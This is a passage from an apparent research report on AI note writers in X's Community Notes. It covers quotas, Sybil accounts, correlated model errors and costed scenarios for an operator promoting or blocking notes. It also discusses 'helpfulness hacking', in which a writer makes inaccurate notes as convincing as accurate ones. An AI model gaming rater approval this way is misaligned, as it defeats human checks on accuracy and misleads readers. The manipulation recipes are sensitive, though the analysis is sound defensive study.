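3. **Likely helpfulness.** ClaimOpinion, the model that also evaluates drafts for AI writers, scores each note. X trained it on raters' past decisions and reasons. At least 15 of the 50 notes must score above the lowest fifth of notes that became Helpful, and at most 15 may score below the lowest twentieth.

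The bar for likely helpfulness is low. An applicant needs 30 percent of its notes to score above the higher mark, and up to 30 percent can score below the lower one. Among notes that became Helpful, 80 percent score above the higher mark and only 5 percent below the lower one.

Only five of the 65 accounts that had begun the process by June 2026 failed the ClaimOpinion test. Another 13 never submitted 50 trial notes. The remaining 47 passed, although 15 of them never published a note.

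The tests keep out broken and abusive programs, but they do little to stop an operator from running many copies of one that works. A program that passes once will probably pass twenty times, and producing the extra trial notes takes only computing time.

### How the quota works

After admission, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

(Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

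Suppose a writer has submitted 100 notes, of which 14 are Helpful, 4 are Not Helpful and 82 need more ratings. Its hit rate is (14 − 4)/100, or 10 percent, which allows 50 notes a day. The quota rises much faster than the hit rate, to 200 notes a day at 15 percent and the maximum of 500 at 20 percent.

X calculates the hit rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that it doesn't penalize writers for choosing posts that few people see.

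Several rules slow a writer down:

- A new writer may submit 10 notes a day until it has submitted 20 in total.
- If three of a writer's last five notes with a verdict were Not Helpful, its quota falls to five a day. If eight of the last ten were, it falls to two.
- In all other cases, the quota is at most five times the writer's average daily output over the past 30 days, though never less than five.

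The limit on growth delays even a good writer. Under these rules, a new account that always used its full quota and kept a hit rate of 20 percent would need about three weeks to reach 50 notes a day and about five weeks to reach 500.

A good record also gives access to more posts. Every admitted writer receives the smallest feed. The two middle feeds, with about 2,300 and 6,500 posts a day, are open to writers with at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5 percent and no more than 10 percent of notes rated Not Helpful. For the largest feed, a writer's Helpful notes must also outnumber its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days.

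Posts reach the larger feeds sooner because X requires fewer signs of doubt before including them. The median post in the smallest feed was about ten hours old, compared with three hours in the largest. A writer with a good record can therefore submit more notes and submit them earlier, when they tend to attract more ratings.

### Twenty quotas instead of one

X sets quotas per account, not per operator. The table applies them to an operator with twenty accounts. It also shows what share of the roughly 165,000 ratings a day in Purnell's seven months of data would be needed to give each of the operator's notes ten ratings.

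| Hit rate | Notes a day, one account | Notes a day, twenty accounts | Ratings needed for ten per note | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 15 | 300 | 3,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 15% | 200 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 24% |
| 20% | 500 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 61% |

Human writers submitted between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month in Purnell's data, or around 2,000 a day. The twenty accounts could submit half as many notes as all human writers together at a hit rate of 10 percent, and about five times as many at 20 percent.

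No operator is likely to reach the limit in the bottom row. A hit rate of 20 percent on 10,000 notes would mean at least 2,000 Helpful notes a day, whereas Miller and colleagues' figures imply that all writers together produced about 250 a day in June 2026. But the 10 percent row is close to current practice. The largest AI writer, which X runs through six accounts, submitted about 40,000 notes in four weeks of June, or about 1,430 a day. A single account could have submitted at most 500 a day.

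Ten ratings per note may also be an underestimate, since the average AI note in Purnell's data received 55. At that rate, 1,000 notes a day would take up a third of all ratings.

A shortage of ratings wouldn't necessarily reduce the quotas. For example, an account might submit 100 notes in two weeks, of which ten become Helpful, none become Not Helpful, 50 remain undecided with at least ten ratings, and 40 receive fewer than ten ratings. The hit rate over all 100 notes is 10 percent, but the 14-day version excludes the last 40 and gives 10 out of 60, or 16.7 percent. X uses the higher figure, so the account may submit 300 notes a day instead of 50. This protects honest writers from bad luck, but it also lets an operator overload the raters without losing quota for notes that receive too few ratings.

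An account with a good record can also write many notes that have little chance of being rated Helpful. If it earns 100 Helpful notes a day and no Not Helpful ones, it can keep its quota of 500 even though the other 400 notes earn neither status. The operator could use those 400 to compete with other people's notes for raters' attention on posts it chooses.

The quota does restrain bad writers. An account with a hit rate of zero can submit only five notes a day, and one that raters keep rejecting can submit only two. An operator with twenty such accounts is limited to between 40 and 100 notes a day. That is a nuisance, but at ten ratings per note it takes up less than 1 percent of all ratings. To flood the system, an operator needs accounts that write reasonably well, and X gives each of those a larger quota.

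### What X allows, and three ways to limit operators

X doesn't treat running several accounts as a breach of its rules. Miller and colleagues list conditions for each account but no limit on accounts per operator. They note that AI writers in general may use several accounts, which makes writers hard to compare.

The most direct remedy is a quota per operator. Twenty accounts with one owner would share a limit of 500 notes a day, however good their notes were. X could apply this to accounts whose owner is known, including its own, but it would lose useful notes. A limit of 500 a day would cut the output of X's own writer by about two thirds, which could remove up to a third of all Helpful notes on the site. The loss would be smaller if the writer dropped its weakest notes first.

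The other objection to a quota per operator is that X would have to know who owns each account. An operator who declared twenty accounts would lose most of their quota, but could keep it all by hiding the connection, so the rule would give operators a reason to hide. X might find some hidden connections through shared payment details or login records, but a careful operator could use different ones for each account. The quota would still be worth having, because it would limit the operators X knows about, who write most of the AI notes today.

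X could charge a one-dollar deposit for each note and return it if the note did well. The cost would then grow with the number of notes, and X would not need to know who owned each AI writer. The difficulty is deciding when to keep the deposit. If X kept it only for Not Helpful notes, an operator submitting 1,000 notes a day would lose about $23 a day, because only 2.3 percent of AI notes in Purnell's data had that status. If X also kept it for notes that needed more ratings, the operator would lose about $900 a day at a success rate of 10 percent. But at the same success rate, a hobbyist submitting ten notes a day would lose about $270 a month, often because nobody had rated the notes.

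Volunteers already pay to take part. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, explains that her AI writer could read posts on X only if she paid for access to X's data or to Grok. She calls this "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post." Li and Bakker could write only as many notes as their budget for language models allowed. As with Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, a deposit large enough to deter a political campaign would exclude most of these volunteers. It would also let hostile raters cost a writer money by voting down its notes.

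Purnell suggests priority routing, which would send raters first to notes by writers with good records. The study identified 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict and weren't blocked by political disagreement. If these were rated Helpful as often as the same writers' notes that did get a verdict, about 6,190 would become Helpful, and the share of AI notes on display would rise from 18 to 38 percent.

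This is probably too optimistic. Notes that received a verdict may be better than the neglected ones, or may concern posts that people care more about. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful, so some of the 7,040 may have few ratings because raters saw them and chose not to rate them.

Priority routing would also make flooding easier for an operator with a good record, who would get both a large quota and the first claim on raters' time. New writers would wait longer, and some would never collect enough ratings to build a record. X already does a little of this by giving notes from "top writers" priority in the notifications it sends to raters, according to Miller and colleagues. Only 3.5 percent of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified, which requires a lifetime hit rate of at least 4 percent and at least ten more Helpful than Not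 Helpful notes. Reserving part of the raters' attention for newcomers would reduce the unfairness, though an operator could claim some of it by opening new accounts.

### Have AI writers crowded people out?

AI writers' share of all notes rose from 0.2 percent in September 2025 to 12.7 percent in March 2026, according to Purnell. Their share of the notes that users see was larger. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, an online tracker, put it at 53.6 percent in May 2026, after a peak of almost 59 percent on 5 May.

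AI writers use fewer ratings per Helpful note than human writers do. Purnell divided all the ratings each group received by its number of Helpful notes and got 304 for AI writers and 908 for humans. AI notes became Helpful twice as often and drew about a third fewer ratings each, an average of 55 compared with 81 for human notes.

 

In Purnell's data, about one in six ratings on AI notes marked the note as unnecessary. Purnell estimates that these ratings took 6,900 hours, assuming a minute and a half per rating.

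Miller and colleagues report that X's own writer produced 41 percent of notes and 52 percent of Helpful notes in June 2026 while using 22 percent of ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as all other writers combined. One reason is that it checks its notes every minute and deletes those that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Both comparisons measure how much rater attention AI notes use, so they don't show whether AI writers take attention away from human notes. Even an efficient writer can do that if it writes enough notes.

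AI writers do not seem to have reduced the number of human notes. It stayed within the same range throughout Purnell's study, and Purnell concludes that AI writers added to human work instead of replacing it. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that everyone except X's writer submitted about 58,000 notes in four weeks of June, still within that range. Human notes that got a verdict also got it slightly faster as Purnell's study went on.

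Less reassuringly, helpful notes by humans seem to have fallen by at least a sixth between September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. Miller and colleagues report that helpful notes from all writers rose by 86 percent over that period, but DiResta reports that X's six accounts wrote 55 percent of them in the last month. The remaining 45 percent equals about 84 percent of the number that people wrote a year earlier, and other AI writers wrote some of it.

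Crowding out could explain this. X's writer now submits the first surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where it and someone else both propose one, and later notes tend to get fewer ratings. But people may have seen a good AI note and decided not to write their own, which would do no harm. Or interest may have been falling anyway. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports research that found note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined in the three months after Grok's launch, before any AI writer had joined.

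A decline in human contributions could reinforce itself. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that people whose first note became Helpful were far more likely to write again. If AI notes earn Helpful status in the easier cases, fewer newcomers will have that early success, and some of the newcomers lost this way would also have become raters. X could test for this by withholding AI notes from randomly selected posts and comparing the number of notes and ratings people contribute there with the number on other posts.

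### Publishing by precedent

If ratings are scarce, X could also try to decide notes with fewer of them. The core model makes this hard because its penalty on the note intercept works like nine extra ratings of zero. Laprevotte shows that a note with ten ratings needs an average unexplained support of about 0.76 to reach the threshold of 0.40, while a note with a hundred needs only 0.44.

Laprevotte's proposal of November 2026, publishing by precedent, replaces this threshold with a comparison to notes X has already published. Besides having evidence at least as strong as five of them, a note must meet three conditions:

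1. No note that X marked Not Helpful had evidence at least as strong on every measure.
2. Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings or more.
3. It would still qualify after one more strongly hostile rating.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670, and matched about three quarters of X's choices. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

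It also added notes that X had not shown. Among raters whom X selected at random, 85.8 percent of the clear verdicts on these notes were "helpful", almost the same as the 86.5 percent for notes that only X published. For notes that both published, the figure was 92 percent.

The rule would ease the shortage of rater attention less than it appears from these numbers. The added notes had a median of 50 ratings, so most had not been overlooked. A note with three or four ratings would still have to wait for more.

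The new rule's effect on security depends on the attack. The table shows how often simulated attacks using established accounts succeeded, first under a rebuilt version of X's core model and then with the new rule added.

| Accounts | Promoting a pending note: core model | With precedent rule | Blocking a published note: core model | With precedent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
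| 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

The rule protects well against a single hostile rater, but much of that advantage is gone by ten accounts. For promotion, the attacker's chance of success increases most at ten accounts, where it more than doubles. With twenty accounts, the rule hardly matters because most attacks of either kind succeed anyway.

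Requiring a note to qualify even without its strongest supporting rating reduces the success rate of five promoting accounts from 17.7 to 11.9 percent. But it also reduces the number of added notes from 35,945 to 19,927 and the median time saved to about ten minutes. Most of the gain in speed thus comes from accepting notes on thin evidence, which also makes promotion easier.

An operator with no rater accounts would benefit from the rule without mounting an attack. X would publish 39 percent more notes if it added the rule to its present system. If a writer's hit rate rose in the same proportion, from 15 to about 21 percent, its quota would rise from 200 to 500 notes a day. X would have to recalculate the quotas when it added the rule, because otherwise raters would have more notes to judge, and the rule is meant to reduce their work.

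## Many accounts with one source: what human approval checks

X itself is the largest operator of AI writers on Community Notes. Its six accounts are Sybil accounts in the technical sense, but they involve no deception because X lists them in its published code, so better detection of fake accounts would change nothing here. The important question is whether it still matters who wrote a note once human raters have approved it.

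### How six accounts came to write most visible notes

In November 2025, CJR reported that eight AI writers together produced 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes, according to Indicator. The public knew these accounts only by aliases, and Indicator described the people behind them as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman replied for X that people clearly valued the notes, since a growing number were appearing. In June, Purnell warned that a few unidentifiable operators might slant the notes or suddenly stop writing them.

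X answered much of the question in early autumn, when Miller and colleagues described its AI note writer in detail and the company released the code. DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator then calculated that X's six accounts had written more than 90 percent of all AI notes in September and 55 percent of all notes with Helpful status.

Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity start-up, automated notes before X did. Indicator had earlier traced the most active contributor to the company, which automatically put notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Its founder, Alex Dulub, wanted to help users and make up for "the limited responsiveness of X's support and technical teams". Purnell counted every note submitted outside the AI interface as human, and found the company's website among the sources those notes cited most often. The AI label therefore depends on how a note was submitted, and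 some automated notes don't carry it.

### X's defence and its critics

Miller and colleagues argue that X's AI note writer has no special privileges. It runs outside the company's internal systems and uses only the public interface. It had to pass the same admission tests as other AI writers and is subject to the same quotas and scoring rules. Anyone may copy the code, and human raters still decide which notes appear. The AI notes also extend coverage. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42 percent had notes only from AI writers and 30 percent had notes only from people.

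DiResta and Mantzarlis accept that the raters are a real filter and that X's notes may simply be better, but they doubt that the competition is equal. X's writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 became Helpful. A volunteer would have to pay for all those drafts. Posts on X are also among the most cited sources in notes, and X's engineers can search them for free, while outsiders must pay. X's accounts had also proposed the first note on 90 percent of the posts that both they and another AI writer covered.

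X's accounts dominate mainly because they write so many notes, not because of the notes' quality. About 9 percent of their notes become Helpful, roughly the same share as for other leading AI writers and lower than for some of the most prolific humans. Miller and colleagues did find that, among notes with enough ratings, X's accounts had a higher success rate than other AI writers, but the difference only just reached statistical significance.

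The rules also give X one advantage. Its note writer uses a version of Grok that the company trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote that X forbids developers to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Grok) on its content. An outsider who follows that rule can copy the published code but cannot train a model on the same data.

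Community Notes was meant to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users. DiResta and Mantzarlis conclude that X has reclaimed much of that power. Whether they are right depends on how much the raters' approval checks.

### The argument from human approval

If trust in a note rests on its evaluators, as Li and colleagues argue, it makes no difference whether one company or a thousand volunteers wrote the notes that passed. The argument needs four assumptions:

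- The raters are independent of the operator.
- They can tell when a note is wrong.
- Their agreement is good evidence that a note is accurate.
- The operator's choice of posts and framing doesn't slant what readers see.

### Independence from the operator

There is no evidence that X rates its own notes or tells anyone how to rate them, so in that sense the raters are independent. But unlike other operators, X admits the raters, maintains the scoring code, decides whom to notify about a note and chooses which contributors to ask for ratings that serve as a check on the rest. Outsiders can rerun the code on the published ratings, which would expose a crude attempt to favour X's notes. A bias in whom X asks would be much harder to detect, because the ratings alone don't show who received a request and ignored it.

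The label on an AI note also doesn't show who runs the writer, so a rater who distrusts X or another operator can't take that into account. Raters can't easily tell when two AI notes on a post have the same source, either. X's writer sometimes produces such pairs: it could submit a second note, from a different version of Grok, on a random 10 percent of posts, and it may add a revised note one or three hours after an unsuccessful one. Li and Bakker point out that people may judge one note after learning something from another, so two notes that make the same claim could look like independent confirmation.

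### What raters notice

The best evidence on how raters judge AI notes comes from Li and Bakker's field trial. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The trial compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
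| Became Not Helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average note intercept, using only raters who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Ratings that praised the note's sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Critical ratings that called the note biased or argumentative | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical ratings that called the note incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

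The AI notes reached Helpful status less often, but they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, and the AI notes scored slightly higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8 percent of the time and preferred the human note 13.2 percent.

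The AI notes' advantage also depends on the rater's politics. In Li and Bakker's model, it is about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among raters in the middle, 0.11 for left-leaning raters with a viewpoint factor of −0.4, and only 0.04 for right-leaning raters at +0.4. It vanishes at about +0.55. When Li and Bakker instead sorted the raters into three groups, the advantage on the right was only about 0.01. So the AI notes were "more popular across the spectrum" on average, but right-leaning raters barely preferred them.

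The last row of the table matters most for the argument from human approval. Raters liked the AI notes' sources and tone, but those who objected to a note called it incorrect about as often whether a machine or a person had written it. The notes may have been equally accurate, or raters may reward good style and miss some of the errors. The trial results don't show which, because Li and Bakker measured what raters thought of the notes and did not have experts check the facts. They also tested only one AI writer, which did best on health claims and conspiracy theories and showed little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

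Raters catch some mistakes. CJR found an AI note claiming that a September 2025 incident happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and another calling him a private citizen. Raters stopped both notes. Anyone who follows the news could easily have spotted these errors.

The note that misdated MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was harder to judge, because raters had to establish when the footage was filmed. Its author, an AI writer with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle, was one of the programme's top contributors, so a good record did not prevent a serious error. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told CJR that she could not remember an earlier case of a false note spreading in screenshots before raters had finished rating it. The AI writer later corrected itself, using a screenshot of its wrong note. Human approval controls what X displays under a post, but it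 does not stop thousands of contributors from seeing and copying a draft before then.

Raters may notice more when they can explain what is wrong. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help to revise. The notes' scores rose most when a revision adopted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim, especially one from an active contributor. This result rests on 285 revisions, and a higher score doesn't prove greater accuracy. Still, it suggests that people can find substantive faults in AI drafts. However, too few people take part, and collaborative notes become Helpful less often than notes by people or AI writers alone.

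### Approval and accuracy

Notes that raters approve have a good record for accuracy. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and human volunteers at the time could not test their drafts against a model of the raters.

X's writer selects for predicted approval at every stage. It samples up to three drafts from each of two models and keeps each model's draft with the highest predicted helpfulness. A version of Grok trained on past notes then rejects drafts that are unlikely to become Helpful. Another check compares each draft with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. These steps save raters' time and may well make the notes better, but they also optimize the writer's notes for the same approval that is supposed to certify them.

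Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed notes are inaccurate, and that raters approve 20 percent of the accurate notes but only 2 percent of the inaccurate ones. About 1 percent of the approved notes are inaccurate. Now suppose a writer learns to make its inaccurate notes as convincing as its accurate ones, so that raters approve 20 percent of both. The inaccurate share of approved notes rises to 10 percent, the same as among all proposed notes, so approval no longer helps separate accurate notes from inaccurate ones. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as language models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

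Nothing suggests that X's writer has gone this far, and one of its checks is aimed directly at accuracy. This check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, so a note about a recycled photograph must link to the same photograph. But Miller and colleagues report only how often raters approved the notes, not how often the notes were accurate. Experts could check a random sample of approved AI notes, as the medical professionals did with notes about vaccines.

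Raters also withhold approval from accurate notes, and this failure is more visible. DiResta built an AI writer for the 2026 midterm elections and approved each note herself before submitting it. One note corrected a false rumour that the candidate James Talarico had been in a mental institution. It was accurate and neutral in tone, but raters didn't pass it, just as they had passed none of the notes on the Los Angeles vote count. Laprevotte cites research finding that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. A missing note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is true.

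### The choice of posts and framing

Raters judge each note separately, and nobody votes on the whole collection. Suppose two parties each publish 100 misleading posts, and an operator writes accurate notes on 80 posts by one party and 20 by the other. If raters approve a quarter of the notes about each party, readers see 20 corrections of the first party and five of the second. Every visible note is accurate and has support from raters on both sides, but together they give the impression that the first party misleads people four times as often as the second. Bridging cannot correct this, because the scoring rule has no information about the posts the operator skipped.

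X's writer chooses among posts, though no one has shown that it chooses them by party. A program called the Notable Post Model predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note, using features such as its text, language, reach and author. In June 2026 it let through 17 percent of the posts in the largest feed. Those posts included 56 percent of the posts on which people had written Helpful notes, compared with 73 percent for the full feed.

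This is a sensible way to save raters' time. But a program that learns from past agreement will probably favour subjects raters agree on and pass over those that tend to divide them, such as election rumours. X's users also influence the choice of subjects through their requests, and outsiders can inspect the program's training code. Miller and colleagues break the results down by topic, but not by the politics of the people whose posts received notes, which a test for slant would need.

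The interface also allows AI writers to classify a post only as misleading. Human writers can add context to a post they consider accurate, and 17.6 percent of the human notes in Purnell's data did so. This restriction may add to the number of unnecessary AI notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

Raters can therefore reject an unnecessary correction, but only other writers can supply a missing one. This makes it hard to interpret the 42 percent of noted posts that had only AI notes. People may have been satisfied with the AI note, but raters on those posts could only accept or reject it, with no human version for comparison.

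### Why twenty writers on one model are not twenty opinions

Like the twenty hobbyists with one shared model, AI writers that run on the same language model can repeat its mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. This is also true, to a surprising degree, of writers that run on different models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. Each model had to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and calculated how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k voters are worth:

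effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine models, the result is 2.2. All nine got the same 51 questions wrong, whereas nine independent voters would have all missed fewer than one question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time.

For twenty AI writers with the same correlation, the formula gives 2.4 effective votes, and adding more writers could never raise that above 2.6. These figures are for different models. Twenty copies of one program would be much more alike, and at a correlation of 0.9 they would be worth 1.1 votes. Judging pairs of sentences is a different task from researching a news story, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the formula shows how quickly extra writers stop adding information.

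Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

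An operator might hope to avoid this by having one company's model write the notes and another's check them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this helps less than one would expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

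p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Choosing an accurate checker helps more than choosing one from a different model family. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8 percent, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found this same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. They tested 15 openly available models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. In their tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when they used a second method to read the verdicts.

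Community Notes doesn't count how many notes agree, so an error shared by several notes doesn't directly raise their scores, but it does harm in other ways. X's writer uses versions of Grok both to draft notes and to reject weak drafts, so the version checking a draft may accept a mistake made by the version that wrote it. Separate operators can also depend on the same model. Li and Bakker's writer, an academic project with no stake in X, used Grok to gather evidence before an OpenAI model wrote the note. A rater who checks a note by asking Grok may also get the same wrong answer.

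AI writers also rely on the same sources. DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her program had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeated what officials had already published. Other AI writers probably have the same problem. If the only article they can access contains an error, twenty writers may all cite that article, even if they use different models.

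### Remedies

Li and colleagues wrote their paper before the first AI writer started work. They imagined an open interface where everyone's notes would compete on equal terms and raters would select the best. They worried about persuasive falsehoods, overloaded raters, a bland uniform style and human writers losing interest. They did not list the possibility that one operator would write most of the notes, and their remedies only partly address it.

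The proposal to verify that every rater account belongs to a different person would protect the vote against Sybil accounts, but it would not stop one operator from dominating the writing of notes.

They also suggest grouping near-identical notes and showing raters a small, varied selection, so that twenty copies of one argument don't crowd out a different one. But X would run the selection, so it would decide which of its competitors' notes raters saw alongside its own. Publishing the selection code and a list of the notes it withheld would at least let others check its choices.

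AI could also assist raters, for instance by having one model attack a note while another defends it. A rater could then judge their arguments instead of assessing the note from scratch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these assistants might make the same errors as the writers, and Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen often. The attacking model would be most useful if it had different evidence, such as the official websites that AI writers can't read.

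Li and colleagues would also reuse approved notes on similar posts, which would save raters a lot of work. Each approval would then matter more, because one mistake could appear under hundreds of posts.

Purnell recommends that X reward or require transparency from AI writers. The simplest version would put the operator's name on the label of every AI note. Raters could then see when two notes had the same source, and the public would have known in May who was writing half of the notes. Disclosure would not make the competition more equal, though. To do that, X would have to give outside writers what its own writer already has, above all free access to Grok and to the posts on X.

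## One operator with twenty writers, worked through

How much twenty accounts help an operator depends on what the accounts are allowed to do. AI writers can only propose notes. Contributor accounts can also rate them, and their ratings count for much more if the algorithm places the accounts on both sides of the viewpoint scale. A company that runs the platform may not need to cast any ratings.

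The calculations for these cases use the line-fitting model with X's scaling of the penalties. They assume raters of average leniency with fixed viewpoint factors, and they cover only the core formula unless a safeguard is mentioned.

### Twenty writers and no raters

The interface gives AI writers no command for rating notes, so the operator's twenty writers can't add anything to a note's score, and running more of them wouldn't change that.

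But this guarantee covers only the score of each note. X limits how much an AI writer may submit by treating each account as a separate writer, but here one operator runs all twenty. At a hit rate of 10 percent, each account may submit 50 notes a day, so the operator may submit 1,000. Splitting the work raises the operator's limit even if the notes get no better. Under the quota formula that Miller and colleagues published, one account that earns 100 Helpful notes a day, with none Not Helpful, may submit at most 500. If the same 100 are spread evenly across twenty accounts, the operator may submit 1,000.

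The operator also gets up to twenty attempts at the same post, because each account can write one note per post. Suppose each note has a 9 percent chance of becoming Helpful, roughly the rate for leading AI writers. If the results were independent, at least one of the twenty notes would become Helpful 85 percent of the time.

The true figure must be well below that, though nobody has measured it. The same people would be judging the same facts, and Li and Bakker's raters usually gave two notes on one post the same rating. The notes would also compete for ratings. If raters spread 100 ratings evenly across a post's notes, each of the twenty would get five, which is too few. X's own writer limits itself with a component called the Revision Rejector, which compares a second note with the first and drops it if it adds too little.

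The feeds restrict which posts the operator can reach. In June 2026, the posts in even the largest feed accounted for only about 8 percent of all views on X. But the operator can skip any post in the feeds, and no theorem about ratings limits the slant this can produce.

### Twenty raters on one side

The operator now needs ordinary contributor accounts, which can both write and rate. Suppose it has 20, all with a viewpoint factor of +0.4. Each writes one note and rates the other 19 notes helpful. Every note then has 19 helpful ratings from the operator's other accounts, nearly twice the working minimum of ten. Together, the accounts have cast 380 ratings.

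All twenty notes still fail. Nineteen ratings at +0.4 give a note an intercept of 0.29 and a viewpoint factor of 0.58, so it misses both conditions for Helpful status. If viewpoint factors are held fixed, the calculated intercept never rises above 0.37, however many accounts the operator adds at the same position. Nobody has proved this limit for the full system.

The ceiling also depends on the accounts leaning strongly to one side. At a lean of +0.2, the same 19 ratings give an intercept of 0.395, and one more would be enough to reach 0.40. In that case the note fails because X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

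The operator does gain the power to block notes. Twenty hostile ratings at −0.4 can bring a note's intercept below 0.40 even if about 56 other raters, evenly divided between the sides, all found it helpful. Selvam and colleagues mention that, in some cases, a note that is already Helpful loses its status only when its intercept falls below 0.39. That rule makes blocking slightly harder, but the twenty accounts could still overcome about 54 unanimous raters.

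Cross-rating leaves a pattern that X can look for. Twenty accounts form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and both members of each pair give the same rating to the 18 notes that the other accounts wrote. Two volunteers who each picked 100 notes at random from the 1.85 million in Selvam and colleagues' data would share an average of 0.005 notes, but real volunteers overlap much more because many rate notes on the same popular posts. A shared rating therefore proves little. A group of 190 pairs that all agree on notes from within the group would be harder to explain innocently.

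Doubling the group to forty accounts would give each note about twice as many friendly ratings, but it would roughly quadruple the number of pairs of accounts, to 780. A small group can also stand out. For example, the five accounts that Indicator found in the British election form only ten pairs. X has a check for cliques of raters, but Selvam and colleagues give no figures for how often it catches a group of twenty.

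### The same accounts on both sides

Now suppose ten of the accounts have a viewpoint factor of +0.4 and ten have −0.4. They write the same notes and cast the same 380 ratings, but each note's intercept is now 0.45 and its viewpoint factor is almost zero. If nobody else rates the notes, all twenty notes meet the core conditions, and each has at least four helpful ratings from each side.

Bridging protects against a bloc only if each account's rating history reflects someone's real opinions, and these accounts' histories don't. The accounts' rating scores would also rise once the notes became Helpful.

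But the table shows that this synthetic consensus is fragile. The critics in the table are average raters at +0.4 or −0.4 who rate the note not helpful.

| Position of the 19 friendly accounts | Honest critics | Note intercept | Meets the core conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at +0.4 | 0 | 0.29 | No |
| All at +0.2 | 0 | 0.395 | No |
| Ten on one side, nine on the other | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Ten on one side, nine on the other | 1 | 0.42 | Yes |
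| Ten on one side, nine on the other | 2 | Just below 0.40 | No |
| Ten on one side, nine on the other | 10, evenly split | 0.24 | No |

Two honest critics are enough to stop a note that has no genuine support. A helpful rating from an average rater leaves 0.66 to explain, 0.26 above the threshold. A not helpful rating leaves −0.34, 0.74 below the threshold, so each critic cancels nearly three friendly accounts.

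Simulations by Selvam and colleagues and by Laprevotte showed that the operator has more influence over notes that honest raters already half support. An operator with twenty accounts can therefore settle a close decision more easily than push through a note that people reject.

Twenty accounts at $3 each cost $60 a month. Selvam and colleagues expect the cost per account to stay roughly constant up to dozens of accounts, so their estimate should apply here. The 380 ratings, at five cents each, add $19, so a full round of twenty notes costs $79. That is about $4 per note, compared with $30.50 when ten accounts promote a single note. Reusing the accounts lowers the cost per note but also makes the 190 pairs easier to notice. The $79 excludes the six months the accounts need to reach the minimum age, during which the phone plans alone could cost $360.

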